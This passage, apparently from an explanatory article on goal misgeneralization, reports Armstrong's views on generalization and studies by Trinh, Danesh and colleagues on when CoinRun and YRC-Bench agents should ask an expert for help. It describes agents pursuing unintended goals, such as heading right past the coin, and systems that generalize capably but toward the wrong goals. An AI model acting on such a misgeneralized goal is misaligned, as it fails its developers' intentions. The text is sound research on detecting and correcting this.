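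He illustrated this by asking Claude Fable 5 about a story in which a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener then grabs a "fellow" by the neck and argues that he isn't a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. The model answered that the fellow was human. It mentioned the similar story of Diogenes, who held up a plucked chicken to mock Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped, but missed the possibility that this fellow was also a chicken.

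Armstrong acknowledges that this is a single, deliberately misleading prompt, and "fellow" usually means a person. One reader replied that the model had only a few words to go on, while anyone at the scene would have seen a chicken. Armstrong agreed that a program that described scenes well could solve this problem, but he expects such descriptions to fail in other unfamiliar situations. He also admitted that both sides can take the record so far as confirmation, with new failures supporting his view and successful fixes supporting the view that ordinary progress will be enough.

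Two other difficulties came up in the replies. A system that gets better at handling new situations may not pursue the right goals in them. Armstrong agrees and considers this the main problem to solve. A reader also asked how anyone could verify that a system's actions served the intended values. Armstrong's answer was to test the system, and partly to prove that it extends human values at least as well as a person would, but this depends on first finding a good theory of generalization.

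An AI that can tell "get the coin" from "go right" doesn't necessarily adopt the goal its developers intended. This weakens an older objection to the ACE work, which holds that any AI capable of scientific research would notice by itself that both goals fit its experience, and would run an experiment or ask someone. On that view, the most capable systems would have the least trouble with this kind of ambiguity.

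### Which signals tell an agent to ask for help?

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent could recognize when it needed help. They trained one agent with the coin at the far right and an "expert" agent with the coin in random places. At any step in the test levels, the first agent could ask the expert to choose its action.

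They compared several signals for when to ask. Five used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, for example by asking when even its most probable action had a low probability. Two used Deep SVDD, a method that learns to place familiar examples inside a small sphere and treats distance from the centre as a sign of unfamiliarity. One version used the raw picture and the other the agent's internal representation of it.

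The agent got more coins with every signal than when it never asked. The five uncertainty signals did about equally well. Deep SVDD did slightly better than these when it used the raw picture and clearly better when it used the internal representation. But asking at random, equally often, beat the uncertainty signals and did about as well as Deep SVDD.

The uncertainty signals usually came too late. The agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so the expert had more chances to guide the agent before it missed the coin.

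To find out how much better the timing of help requests could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels, which developers normally couldn't do. Both did far better than all the other signals. The first received the raw image and triggered requests in 11.4% of steps with the coin visible and in none without it. The second received only the agent's internal representation and triggered requests in 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% of steps without it. Most of its requests came near ledges, where coins often were.

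The researchers suggest that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. The agent had no need to distinguish the coin from the end of the level during training, so it may never have learned to. If the researchers are right, the standard example of goal misgeneralization may partly be a case of lost information too. ACE needed only 100,000 further time steps, compared with 200 million in the original training, so developers may be able to quickly teach an agent to go for the coin. But the paper gives too little detail to show what the agent had already learned.

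*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and robot tasks. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, also lets the agent take back control from the expert. None of the 23 methods tested was the best in more than three environments. Asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. Uncertainty signals clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, the reverse of the CoinRun result, so the better signal seems to depend on the task.

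Danesh and colleagues also trained controllers with access to the test conditions, and these did much better in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15 of the 19, controllers that received the raw observation did better than those that received only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. The researchers conclude that an agent trained only to do its task doesn't acquire useful information about when it needs help. Their experts were programs, and every request for help carried the same penalty, so the results don't show how well these signals would work with people, who may tire of frequent requests.
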